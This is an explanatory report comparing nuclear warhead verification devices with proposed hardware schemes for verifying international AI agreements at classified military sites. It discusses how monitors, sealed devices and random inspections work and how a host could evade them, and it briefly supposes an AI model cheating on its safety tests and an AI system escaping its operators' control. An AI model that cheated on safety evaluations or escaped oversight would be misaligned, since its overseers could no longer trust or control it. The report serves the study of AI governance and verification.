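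In June 2009 VNIIEF demonstrated the device to American observers over three days. Kondratov, Livke and colleagues (2010), in *AVNG System Demonstration*, report that the Americans sat in a conference room outside the secure area, followed the tests by telephone and watched the day's video in the afternoon. To check that the video was genuine, they asked the Russian staff by telephone to smile and wave at the camera. Each morning they handed over an unpredictable object, such as an airline baggage tag, and later looked for it in the recording.

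The device's lights were correct every time, including for two 1 kg plutonium sources and an imitation that contained no plutonium. A 3.5 kg plutonium source with a ratio of 0.07 produced three green lights. On the last day, the staff filled in a groove that marked one container as unclassified, then measured it again in secure mode. They also opened a door and cut the power during measurements, and the computers shut down safely. The published schedule does not include a fourth plutonium source. Its mass of 2 kg and ratio of 0.10 were right at the limits, where mistakes are most likely.

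The demonstration is good evidence that the design worked and that Russian security officials could accept a device they had helped design. It is much weaker evidence that they would accept American electronics, because a Russian institute built and operated the whole system. The Americans never had the device to themselves and never saw the Russians use it on a secret object.

Luke (2010), in *AVNG as a Test Case for Cooperative Design*, concluded that adversaries can design monitoring equipment together, but only with a great deal of work. The engineers met twice a year and held monthly calls in the early years, but Luke thought the project took much too long, partly because of staff turnover and delays over budgets and policy. Luke also assumed that the host would supply even jointly designed equipment, because it has to meet the host's own safety and security rules.

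### The UK–Norway device

Britain and Norway began a similar project in 2007. No nuclear-armed state had tried to develop such equipment with a state that had no nuclear weapons, and Britain could not share warhead secrets with Norway. The two countries agreed on a design, and each built a prototype from standard commercial parts. A detector sent its readings to a small battery-powered unit, which showed a red or green light and then erased its data.

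*The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010), a paper by the two countries, describes the first field test of the information barrier, during an exercise in Norway in June 2009. Norway played the nuclear-armed host and dismantled a mock bomb that contained radioactive cobalt instead of plutonium. Britain played the inspector. The inspectors used the barrier four times, and each time it correctly confirmed that the cobalt was present.

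The test did not settle whether the two sides could trust the equipment. The host supplied everything the inspectors used in the secure area, and the participants only pretended to certify and authenticate it. They were also friendly governments that wanted the exercise to succeed.

The engineers later adapted the device to real plutonium and tested it on samples of several hundred grams at Dounreay in Scotland in 2012. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2015) reports that the engineers wrote the software twice, once in Ada and once in assembly code, to compare how easily someone could authenticate each version. People can read Ada fairly easily, but another program must translate it for the processor. Assembly code is much closer to the processor's own instructions. The two governments still called the device a research tool and expected several difficulties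 in using it at a working site.

The project's participants also drew attention to what they call the initialisation problem. A barrier that detects the right kind of plutonium cannot distinguish a warhead from a plain lump of the same metal. If a host presented a lump as a warhead on the first day, inspectors could track it perfectly through every later stage and still believe it was a warhead. The host's records can help, but only if measurements support them.

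### Why no treaty has used one

Arms control treaties have mostly limited missiles and bombers instead of warheads. One reason, according to *Nuclear disarmament verification via resonant phenomena*, is that missiles and bombers are a reliable guide to how many weapons a country could use in a war. Another, according to *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*, was the difficulty of checking warheads without leaking their design. Under New START, the last major US–Russian nuclear treaty, inspectors could use neutron detectors, but only to confirm that an object was not nuclear. That check needs no information barrier, because the absence of radiation reveals nothing about a weapon.

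Russia has accepted American monitoring of less sensitive material. Under an agreement that ran from 1993 to 2013, it diluted uranium from weapons into fuel for American power stations, and the United States could monitor the dilution. By that stage the uranium no longer had the shape of a weapon part.

Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, argue that warhead measurements have not been used in arms control because the hardware and software are not trusted. After thirty years of research, they say, nobody had built an information barrier that a host would allow near secret items and that inspectors would also believe. Politics must also be part of the explanation, because the US and Russian governments ended the Trilateral Initiative before anyone could test that trust at a real site. Another attempt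 is unlikely soon. New START has expired, and *Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament Verification* (2026) notes that no nuclear arms control agreement is now in force.

### Choosing copies at random

Building several identical devices is one way to avoid the dispute over the last private inspection. *Random Selection as a Confidence Building Tool* (MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues, 2010) describes the method. The host presents the copies, and the inspectors randomly choose one for the measurement and one or more others to examine at home for as long as they like. The host has less reason to object to this because the copies that leave have never measured anything secret. The 2012 Los Alamos paper adds joint design at the start, certification of every copy before the random selection, and a joint test of the chosen device before use.

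Suppose the host has altered one of 10 copies, and the inspectors take apart 5 chosen at random. They have a one in two chance of catching the alteration. If the host has altered two copies, it escapes detection only if both are among the 5 left intact, which has a probability of 5/10 × 4/9 = 2/9. The inspectors therefore catch the host 7 times out of 9, or about 78% of the time.

| Altered copies out of 10 | Inspectors find at least one | Inspectors find none and use an altered copy |
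|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10% |
| 2 | 78% | 9% |
| 3 | 92% | 5% |
| 5 | 99.6% | 0.4% |
| 6 or more | 100% | 0% |

The last column gives the host's chance of successfully cheating, which requires the altered copy to be put into use rather than kept as a spare. With one altered copy, that chance is 1 in 10 however many of the other copies the inspectors take apart. Few governments would risk a 50% chance of exposure for a 10% chance of falsifying one measurement. The host is more likely to be exposed if inspectors take more copies apart, and less likely to succeed if more copies are built.

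The figures hold only if inspectors recognise an altered copy whenever they open one. If they noticed the change only one time in five, a host that altered a single copy would face a 10% risk of exposure instead of 50%. A host that found an undetectable change could alter all 10 copies, and the random choice would offer no protection.

They also assume that nobody alters the chosen device after the draw, when it may be in the host's building, far from the border. MacArthur and colleagues therefore think random selection changes the authentication problem without solving it. Inspectors gain time and privacy to examine the copies, but they have to keep track of both the chosen device and the copies they take home.

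Seals can help inspectors detect tampering. In the UK–Norway exercise, inspectors mixed glitter into glue, applied it to the host's seals and photographed the random pattern. A replacement seal would have had a different pattern, and inspectors could spot the difference by switching quickly between two photographs. The method worked well on individual seals, but some seals peeled off the painted walls, and the vehicles were almost impossible to seal properly. The participants doubted that the seals would be adequate for long periods, because a host can use the resources of a state to look for weaknesses.

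A final test on site would offer some further protection but is hard to arrange. The natural method is to measure a known piece of plutonium, but the host would probably know which piece was in the device and could make the device respond correctly. An electronic generator could imitate the detector's signals, but this would test everything except the detector. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) explores another approach, in which inspectors run a device through many unusual settings and compare its responses with those of an untampered one. This could expose many changes, but perhaps not a hidden switch triggered by a particular signal.

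### Processors from the 1970s

Inspectors who take a device apart learn more if they can understand every component. Most information barriers have been more complicated than their designers wanted, and one American system ran a version of Windows XP. Kütt and Glaser instead built theirs around the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor, in an Apple IIe home computer. The 6502 has only 4,237 transistors, and enthusiasts have photographed its circuits and rebuilt them transistor by transistor. Its makers also could not plausibly have hidden a backdoor to defeat a warhead detector designed forty years later.

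The prototype compares each item with a template, which is a stored measurement of a genuine one. It counts 262,144 gamma rays and sorts them into 12 groups by energy. It then calculates a score for how far the counts differ from the template:

χ² = sum over the 12 groups of (measured count − template count)² ÷ template count

If the template has 10,000 counts in a group and the measurement has 10,500, that group adds 500² ÷ 10,000 = 25 to the score. Governments would have to agree on the highest acceptable total score, which Kütt and Glaser set at 100 for their trial. They took 150 measurements of a matching item and 150 of one that differed slightly, and the scores clearly separated the two. At the radiation levels they expect one metre from a warhead, a measurement would take two to three minutes.

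The trial shows that a very old processor is fast enough, but not how well the device would distinguish a warhead from a careful imitation, because the test items were small laboratory sources of cobalt, with or without a little caesium. The program is about 4,000 bytes, or roughly two pages of plain text, and experts from both sides could read every instruction.

Some parts would still need checking, including the prototype's commercial power module and the separate chip that converts the detector's signals into numbers. A dishonest host could also put a modern processor inside an old casing, so Kütt and Glaser suggest using high-resolution X-rays to compare the 6502 with its known design. They also suggest replacing electronic memory with punched cards. The template is also a problem because it contains secret information that somebody has to store.

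### Comparing warheads without recording the secret

In 2014 Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston published a method that avoids recording the secret measurement. They borrowed the zero-knowledge proof from cryptography, which lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In this case the host proves that the item under inspection is identical to a reference warhead.

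The host sends neutrons through the warhead towards an array of small detectors, where they produce visible bubbles. The number of bubbles in each detector would normally reveal something about the warhead's structure. To prevent this, the host secretly puts some bubbles into each detector beforehand. If a genuine warhead would add 300 bubbles to one detector, the host starts it with 700 to bring the total to 1,000, and prepares every other detector to reach the same total. With a genuine warhead, the inspectors count about 1,000 bubbles in every detector and never see the number 300. A fake that let more neutrons through and added 400 bubbles would bring that detector's total to 1,100.

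A dishonest host could start the detector with 600 bubbles so that the fake gives the right total. The host therefore has to prepare two supposedly identical sets of detectors, and the inspectors choose at random which set to use on the reference warhead and which on the inspected item. A set prepared for the fake would give the wrong total on the reference warhead. If the host has prepared a different set for each object, it has a one in two chance of escaping detection, because the inspectors must use each set on the object it was prepared for. Over five rounds with new detectors, the chance of escaping every time is 1 in 32, or about 3%.

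The bubble detectors contain no electronics, which removes most of what the two sides would otherwise have to certify and authenticate. But the reference warhead must be genuine, so the initialisation problem remains. Kütt and Glaser mention one possible answer: inspectors could pick a warhead at random from those already mounted on missiles or aircraft. Also, if the host's staff accidentally misaligned the warhead, the uneven counts might reveal part of its design. Princeton researchers later tested the method on arrangements of metal cubes, not warheads. Work on related methods continues, for example in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026).

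### How AI chips differ

Nobody can prove that chips in the H20's family are free of backdoors, and they have about 19 million times as many transistors as the 6502. Some designs for AI verification would leave the AI chip alone and put a simpler device beside it, but a simple device may be too slow. The Apple IIe prototype can take in at most 20,000 one-byte readings per second, while a fast network link between AI servers can carry 400 gigabits (50 billion bytes) per second, 2.5 million times as much. A processor from the 1970s could examine only a tiny sample of that traffic.

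Software also changes much more often in an AI data centre than in an information barrier, which can run the same program for decades. Once both sides trust that program, they only need to check that the installed copy matches the trusted one bit for bit, which Brotz calls an exact comparison. New software requires a functional comparison, in which experts work out whether it does everything the two sides agreed on and nothing else. This is harder and leaves more room for doubt. AI operators regularly update firmware and drivers, and both governments would have to do a new functional comparison for each update that affected the monitoring. The host could freeze its software, but it would then miss security fixes.

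Plutonium stays radioactive for many thousands of years, so inspectors who arrive late can still measure it. A computation leaves no such trace, so monitoring has to happen while the chip is working, or the chip has to keep a log that inspectors can trust later. Either way, the mechanism may have to run for years inside or next to the machine that handles secrets, whereas a warhead detector runs for minutes or hours and contains no secrets when it is off.

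Random selection, however, might suit AI chips better than warhead detectors, because manufacturers produce chips in large, nearly identical batches. Participants in the Trilateral Initiative informally treated the misuse of about 1% of the monitored material as strategically important and planned their samples around that figure. If a ministry with 10,000 AI chips had altered 1% of them, inspectors who took apart 300 at random would have about a 95% chance of opening at least one altered chip. At the reported H200 price of $27,000, the destroyed chips would cost about $8 million. The inspectors would have to draw the sample before the chips handled secret work, and seal the rest. They would also have to recognise an altered chip, which is doubtful if the change is inside the silicon.

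## Designs for AI verification that rival states might admit to secret sites

Inspectors could easily miss an alteration inside an AI chip's silicon, so most recent designs for checking an AI agreement rely at least partly on a simpler device outside the chip. The host would still have to let that device into the building, and often the people who inspect it. No government is known to have installed one in a classified data centre, so the case for each design still rests on analysis.

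### A second processor in a sealed case

The most ambitious design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, part of a series commissioned by the British research agency ARIA, describes a tamper-proof case containing an AI chip and a second chip called the guarantee processor. Everything that enters or leaves the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor, which can therefore add up the computation in a training run. It can sign a statement that the training used fewer than, say, 10²⁶ operations, without giving the exact number. If someone tries to open the case, a separate circuit erases the private key. A stricter version also destroys the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

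In the mildest form of the scheme, the owner can run anything and uses the guarantee processor only to prove claims. In the stricter form, the processor enforces rules, for example by refusing a large training run that lacks agreed safety tests, and the participating states must sign any change to the rules. The difference matters greatly to a defence ministry because the processors might have to install an update every three months or so, or else block the AI chip from operating. If an update needed a rival's signature, the rival could stop the ministry's chips within months by not signing. The designers propose a baseline set of rules as a fallback, which would reduce this danger if it let the chips continue their ordinary work. A version that only verifies avoids the problem, but the host can stop reporting at any time.

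*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that government and military data centres could remain air-gapped and release only minimal signed statements of compliance, which a courier could carry out. But it says the first protective cases around the devices would probably not withstand a state that had unlimited time alone with them. It therefore calls for random inspections for signs of tampering, which require a register of who owns each device and ideally where it is. It also suggests that devices log when they are switched off and that a trusted party install cameras. Until the cases were secure enough to leave unattended, the ministry would have to disclose the site and admit visitors.

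The paper gives rivals two main ways to build a guarantee processor that both trust. They could design it together from scratch and justify every choice to each other, as the engineers of the Russian-built plutonium detector partly did. Or each bloc could design and make its own processor, and all data would pass through both. The device would lock if their outputs differed, so neither bloc could use a backdoor in its own processor to leak data or approve a false statement. But either bloc could also halt the machine by making its processor give a wrong answer, which would trigger the lock. A hidden timer could set off the wrong answer even behind an air gap.

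Rivals would also have to watch the factories. The paper suggests that representatives of each bloc work on site and that inspectors examine about one finished device in 1,000 in great detail. If a state had altered 1,000 devices, the inspectors would have a 63% chance of picking at least one of them. With 100, the chance would fall to about 10%, and an attacker who wants to steal a single AI model may need only one altered device. Allocating devices to customers at random would make it harder for an attacker to steer the altered ones to a particular ministry.

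Verification might also benefit the host. If a model in a military laboratory cheated on its safety tests, the laboratory could use its signed records to prove this to a rival state. Without proof, the rival might dismiss the warning as a trick to slow its own programme.

### Why several designs stay outside the chip

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose six layers of verification for activities that use thousands of AI chips over several months:

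1. Security functions built into the AI chips.
2. Network taps, which record data passing between the chips.
3. Analogue sensors, which measure such things as power use.
4. Programmes that protect and reward whistleblowers.
5. Interviews with staff.
6. Ordinary intelligence gathering by each state.

Each complete layer should be able to detect a large violation by itself, so a cheater would have to defeat all of them. The researchers, who interviewed 18 experts, have the least confidence in current versions of the first layer. Chip companies often sacrifice security to compete on speed, the verifier may distrust the factory, and nobody can repair a flaw in finished silicon. Replacing four million Nvidia H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

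An external device can be slow and simple, and technicians can attach it to chips already in use. It is also quicker to produce. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a 2024 report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, estimates that adding a secure processor and tamper-proof case to existing chips or servers would take one to three years. It estimates two to five years for new AI chips with the functions built in, including the time to replace older chips.

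External equipment lets the host keep using AI chips it trusts. China's military could continue to use Huawei's chips, and American inspectors would not have to trust signatures from a root of trust built by Chinese industry. The host could also scan the equipment, control its power supply and cables, and unplug it in an emergency. Unplugging it might break the agreement but would not disable the data centre.

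In exchange, the host has to accept a device that monitors its work at close range. A network tap records a random sample of the traffic between racks, servers or individual chips, and software compares the sample with the job the host declared. This works only if the traffic is unencrypted or the tap has the key. A classified site that encrypts its internal traffic would therefore have to make an exception for equipment that a rival helped to design. The most revealing taps would also require companies to redesign network parts that are proprietary or sit in the same package as the AI chip. Taps farther from the chips are easier to install but reveal less about the work.

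Power sensors collect less sensitive data, but their readings are harder to interpret. Suppose 10,000 chips and their cooling equipment draw 10 megawatts, or 240 megawatt-hours a day, while the declared jobs should have used only 200. The extra 40 megawatt-hours, enough to run about 1,700 chips all day, could come from a secret training run or from inefficient software. The verifier would want more detail to find out which, so imprecise monitoring can lead to more intrusive requests. Baker and colleagues accept that a small share of undeclared work could stay hidden in the margin of error.

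These sensors would also record the kind of power and radio signals that TEMPEST shielding is meant to contain. At a classified site, the raw readings would have to stay inside the shielding, behind something like an information barrier. Baker and colleagues recognise that taps and sensors could conceal tools for spying or sabotage. They suggest that all parties use the same simple, published designs, and that the host scan the devices, take apart a random sample and physically limit what the devices can transmit.

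The staff-based layers need no new technology, but they are poorly suited to military sites. A small, vetted and closely watched team is less likely to include a whistleblower than the 287 people OpenAI credited for its GPT-4 model. In most countries, an official who described a secret project to a foreign inspector would be committing a crime, so the host would have to authorise a narrow set of questions in advance. Foreign intelligence services do not need the host's permission, and each side will assume that the other is using them.

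### A data centre that both sides trust

Power readings can show that a site did more work than it declared, but not that the declared work was real. The verifier can check the declared work by repeating part of it. The host hands over saved copies of a model from different stages of training, together with the code and data, and the verifier reruns randomly chosen segments to see whether the results match. Someone has to provide a computer for these reruns that both sides trust with the host's most valuable secrets.

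Baker and colleagues propose splitting control of such a computer between the verifier and the host. The verifier supplies the machines, guards them and runs the tests. The host controls the room around them, including every cable and every person leaving, and may need to build a metal enclosure to block radio signals. The only information allowed out is a small, agreed result.

A shared data centre is also central to *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues. Their scheme would install single-purpose verification hardware in ordinary data centres and add one mutually verified data centre for confidential checks. They deliberately assume difficult conditions, in which militaries and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work that a treaty may have to cover. They still think states could verify rules on data-centre computing within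 a few years if they made a serious effort. For AI in weapons, however, they expect verification to remain limited even after five years of work. One reason, identified in the FlexHEG proposal, is that a military could replace a monitored chip with an unrestricted one when war began.

The location of the shared computer matters a great deal to a defence ministry. If it is in a neutral country, secret models and data have to leave the classified building, presumably encrypted. Putting it on the ministry's own site avoids this but means admitting a rival's servers and technicians.

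MIRI's report warns that hardware backdoors could defeat this kind of verification. Most computer owners can ignore this risk, but here the likely attackers are states. Any of several suppliers, such as Nvidia, TSMC, Micron or Intel, could have introduced a weakness. Both sides might need years of joint work before they trusted the machines. Engineers have built open-source processors that outsiders can inspect, but these are far slower than AI chips. The report also says that several layers of ordinary security might be enough even if the chips are untrustworthy.

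A host that controls the walls, cables and exits can contain leaks from a chip, but these controls do not protect the verifier from a chip that falsely reports a match. If the shared data centre used Nvidia chips, China would worry mainly about false results when an American laboratory was being checked, and mainly about leaks when the laboratory was Chinese. Repeating some tests on chips from another country would reduce the risk of false results, although the host would have to convert its software.

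According to the MIRI report, giving inspectors access can often substitute for verification technology that is not ready. Inspectors could read the code themselves and live on site, with limited contact with home, until the AI secrets they had learned were out of date. Because AI is progressing quickly, that might take only months or a couple of years. The method seems better suited to a commercial laboratory than to a military one, where an inspector might also learn about targets or intelligence sources that stay sensitive for decades.

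The table compares what the main technical designs would ask of a ministry with a classified site.

| Design | What enters the site | Who builds it | Who controls keys or access | What leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlexHEG | Sealed cases around the AI chips, and at first inspectors | Rivals jointly, or each bloc one processor | Each device holds its own key, and states jointly sign any changes to enforced rules | Signed statements of compliance |
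| Network taps | Recorders on the links between chips | Any maker, to a design both sides have examined | The host must give the taps any encryption key | An agreed result, if analysis happens on site |
| Power sensors | Meters on chips or racks | Any maker, to a design both sides have examined | No access to the host's encryption keys | An agreed result, if analysis happens on site |
| Shared data centre | The verifier's servers and staff, if it is on site | The verifier supplies the machines | The verifier runs the machines and the host controls the exits | A test result, but also the secrets themselves if it is off site |

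### Sites that the host does not declare

All these designs check places the verifier already knows about. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for AI agreements and found that the proposals focus mostly on monitoring known facilities and less on tracking new chips and finding hidden ones. In their own scheme, every AI chip above an agreed threshold would be in a monitored facility, where inspectors would initially have continuous physical access. The inspectors would also use cameras, power and network measurements, and reruns of declared work. If doubts remained, the operator would have to switch the hardware off.

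That is the most intrusive arrangement for a military site. Its basic principle is that any facility capable of breaking the agreement must be under control, which leaves no obvious place for an exemption. Koopmanschap and Barten assess only whether the measures are technically feasible, and they acknowledge that legal, commercial and sovereignty problems may prevent verification before technical limits do.

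They expect the search for hidden sites to fail first. A data centre with computing power equal to 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and usually has large cooling equipment that satellites can see. In the one analysis they rely on, a program that examined satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. A data centre equal to 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of coolers as a hospital or hotel, and one equal to 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container. They think even a site equal to 10,000 to 100,000 H100s might escape notice if a state deliberately hid it.

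Sales records provide another check. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace all but roughly a million of the rest. A state that disliked the inspection terms might therefore sign the agreement and hide a site instead of openly refusing.

### Military exemptions and classified clouds

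Governments could avoid most of these problems by leaving military sites out of an agreement, as they have in existing AI law. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even when a private company runs them. The Act does apply if someone later uses the same system for a civilian purpose. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, which countries outside Europe can join, excludes national defence and lets members exempt activities that protect their national security.

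These exclusions are weak precedents for an agreement between rivals. The Act and the convention mainly protect consumers and citizens' rights, so their drafters could exempt the military without defeating that purpose. A treaty meant to stop any state from building dangerous AI is closer to nuclear arms control, which would be pointless if it exempted the military.

The amount of computing that an exemption would cover is growing. The US government does not publish the size of its classified clouds, but Amazon, which runs some of them, announced in November 2025 that it plans to spend up to $50 billion on AI and supercomputing for US government customers, with construction starting in 2026. The project would add nearly 1.3 gigawatts across its Top Secret and Secret regions and GovCloud, which handles sensitive but unclassified work. At 10 megawatts for every 10,000 H100s, that could power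 the equivalent of about 1.3 million H100s. The classified share is not public, and some of the power will go to other kinds of computing, but if a tenth of it supplied AI chips for classified work, it could power the equivalent of 130,000 H100s.

### What 100,000 exempt chips could do

Suppose an agreement exempts a military site with 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, which is roughly the speed of an H100. In practice the chips might achieve 40% of that during training. Over 90 days, or 7.776 million seconds, the site could perform:

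100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations

Koopmanschap and Barten list the limits in the four proposals that set one. A draft treaty by Aaron Scher and colleagues would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and a plan by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues sets the limit at 10²⁵. Proposals by Andrea Miotti and colleagues and by Anthony Aguirre would both prohibit runs above 10²⁷ and require licences above 10²⁵. The table applies these limits to the example, along with the 10²⁶ reporting threshold from the revoked US executive order. The last column shows how many chips a state could exempt while ensuring that they could not exceed the limit in a year at the same efficiency.

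| Limit in operations | The site's 90-day total compared with the limit | Time for the site to reach it | Largest safe exemption for one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 310 times | 7 hours | 79 chips |
| 10²⁵ | 31 times | 3 days | 790 chips |
| 10²⁶ | 3 times | 29 days | 7,900 chips |
| 10²⁷ | About a third | 290 days | 79,000 chips |

Under the two strictest limits, an exemption of any useful size would make the agreement meaningless. Under the loosest, a state could exempt a large military site without being able to break the limit there quickly. But Miotti and Aguirre also cap the speed of a computing system. At full speed, the example site performs 10²⁰ operations a second, ten times Miotti's maximum and equal to Aguirre's.

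An exemption that is safe at first would also become less safe every year. MIRI's report cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result by about two-thirds annually. After two years at that rate, 79,000 chips could do what would have taken about 711,000 at the start.

### The case for and against exempting military sites

An exemption for secret sites might be necessary to get any agreement. Without one, governments would have to admit a rival's equipment or inspectors to the buildings where a leak would do the most harm, before anyone had tested the equipment there. A treaty that covered only civilian data centres would still slow down the companies that now lead AI development, and it would let engineers find faults in the equipment at less sensitive sites. A state might also declare an exempt site that it would otherwise have hidden, so the verifier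 would at least know that it existed.

The main argument against exempting military sites is that governments could move their most dangerous work into them. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers a future in which the US government takes over the development of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at all mental tasks. In 2024 a congressional commission recommended a programme to develop it on the scale of the Manhattan Project. If Washington or Beijing started such a programme, it would probably be classified, and a military exemption would cover the work that most worried the other side. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that the project include its own team to develop verification technology. The team would have the security clearances, which outside researchers lack, to test monitoring equipment on real secret work.

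A cloud company that serves both civilian and classified customers could also move a commercial training run into its classified facilities. An AI system that escaped its operators' control would be just as dangerous if a military had trained it. Each side would have to assume that the other was making full use of its exemption, so the race that the agreement was supposed to stop could continue in secret. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* warns of this for any scheme that covers only selected data centres.

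The objection is much stronger for training models than for using them. A military that runs finished models to translate documents or sort images needs many chips but does not need to join them together for months of training, and an agreement could take advantage of this difference.

### Between exemption and full inspection

The simplest compromise is to count a military's chips without recording what they do. The verifier could then calculate the most computing the site could perform, as in the table, and the two governments could agree on a limit. The host would reveal the size of its stock but nothing about its programs, and the site would stay air-gapped.

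Inspectors might not have to enter the building. They could count new chips at the factories and deduct each military delivery from an allowance, which would move most of the intrusion from a secret site to a commercial one. For chips the military already has, they would have to rely on the host's declaration or a visit. They could also watch the gates to see whether chips came in or out. American and Soviet inspectors did this at each other's missile plants near the end of the Cold War, and MIRI's report suggests doing the same at AI data centres. Gate monitoring requires the host to disclose the site, but Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were despite the risk of attack.

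Counting chips works only if the allowance is small compared with the limit. A military could have tens of thousands of chips under a limit of 10²⁷, but only 79 under a limit of 10²⁴, which no major power would accept.

A larger allowance might be possible if the chips could not all work together. The MIRI report describes dividing them into groups of perhaps 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. Running a finished language model requires little data to pass between groups, but training one across thousands of chips requires a great deal. Inspectors would check the cables and network equipment and leave cameras behind, but would not need to see any code. According to the report, this could be ready in less than a year with existing technology.

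One group of 128 chips from the example would need about 226 days to reach 10²⁴ operations and more than six years to reach 10²⁵. The method would therefore enforce the looser limits fairly well but not the strictest one. It would also make some permitted work harder, such as processing images and video, and researchers are steadily finding ways to train models over slow connections. A military would also object to having cameras inside the building and to being unable to switch quickly to large-scale training in a crisis, though that delay is the main benefit for the verifier.

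MIRI's report recommends against putting AI data centres in sensitive military facilities, because verification requires so much access. States could instead train their large models in declared data centres, under inspection, and then copy the finished models into classified sites that nobody inspects. The verifier would know how much computing went into each model but would not see the questions that soldiers or intelligence officers asked it.

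This would suit armed forces that mainly use models from commercial companies. It would work less well for those that want to adapt a model with secret data, because adaptation is also training and can take relatively little computing. Scher's draft treaty would prohibit more than 10²³ operations of such further training, which 100,000 exempt chips could perform in about 42 minutes. A treaty with so low a limit would have to monitor the classified site, but a treaty that restricted only the initial training would not need to.
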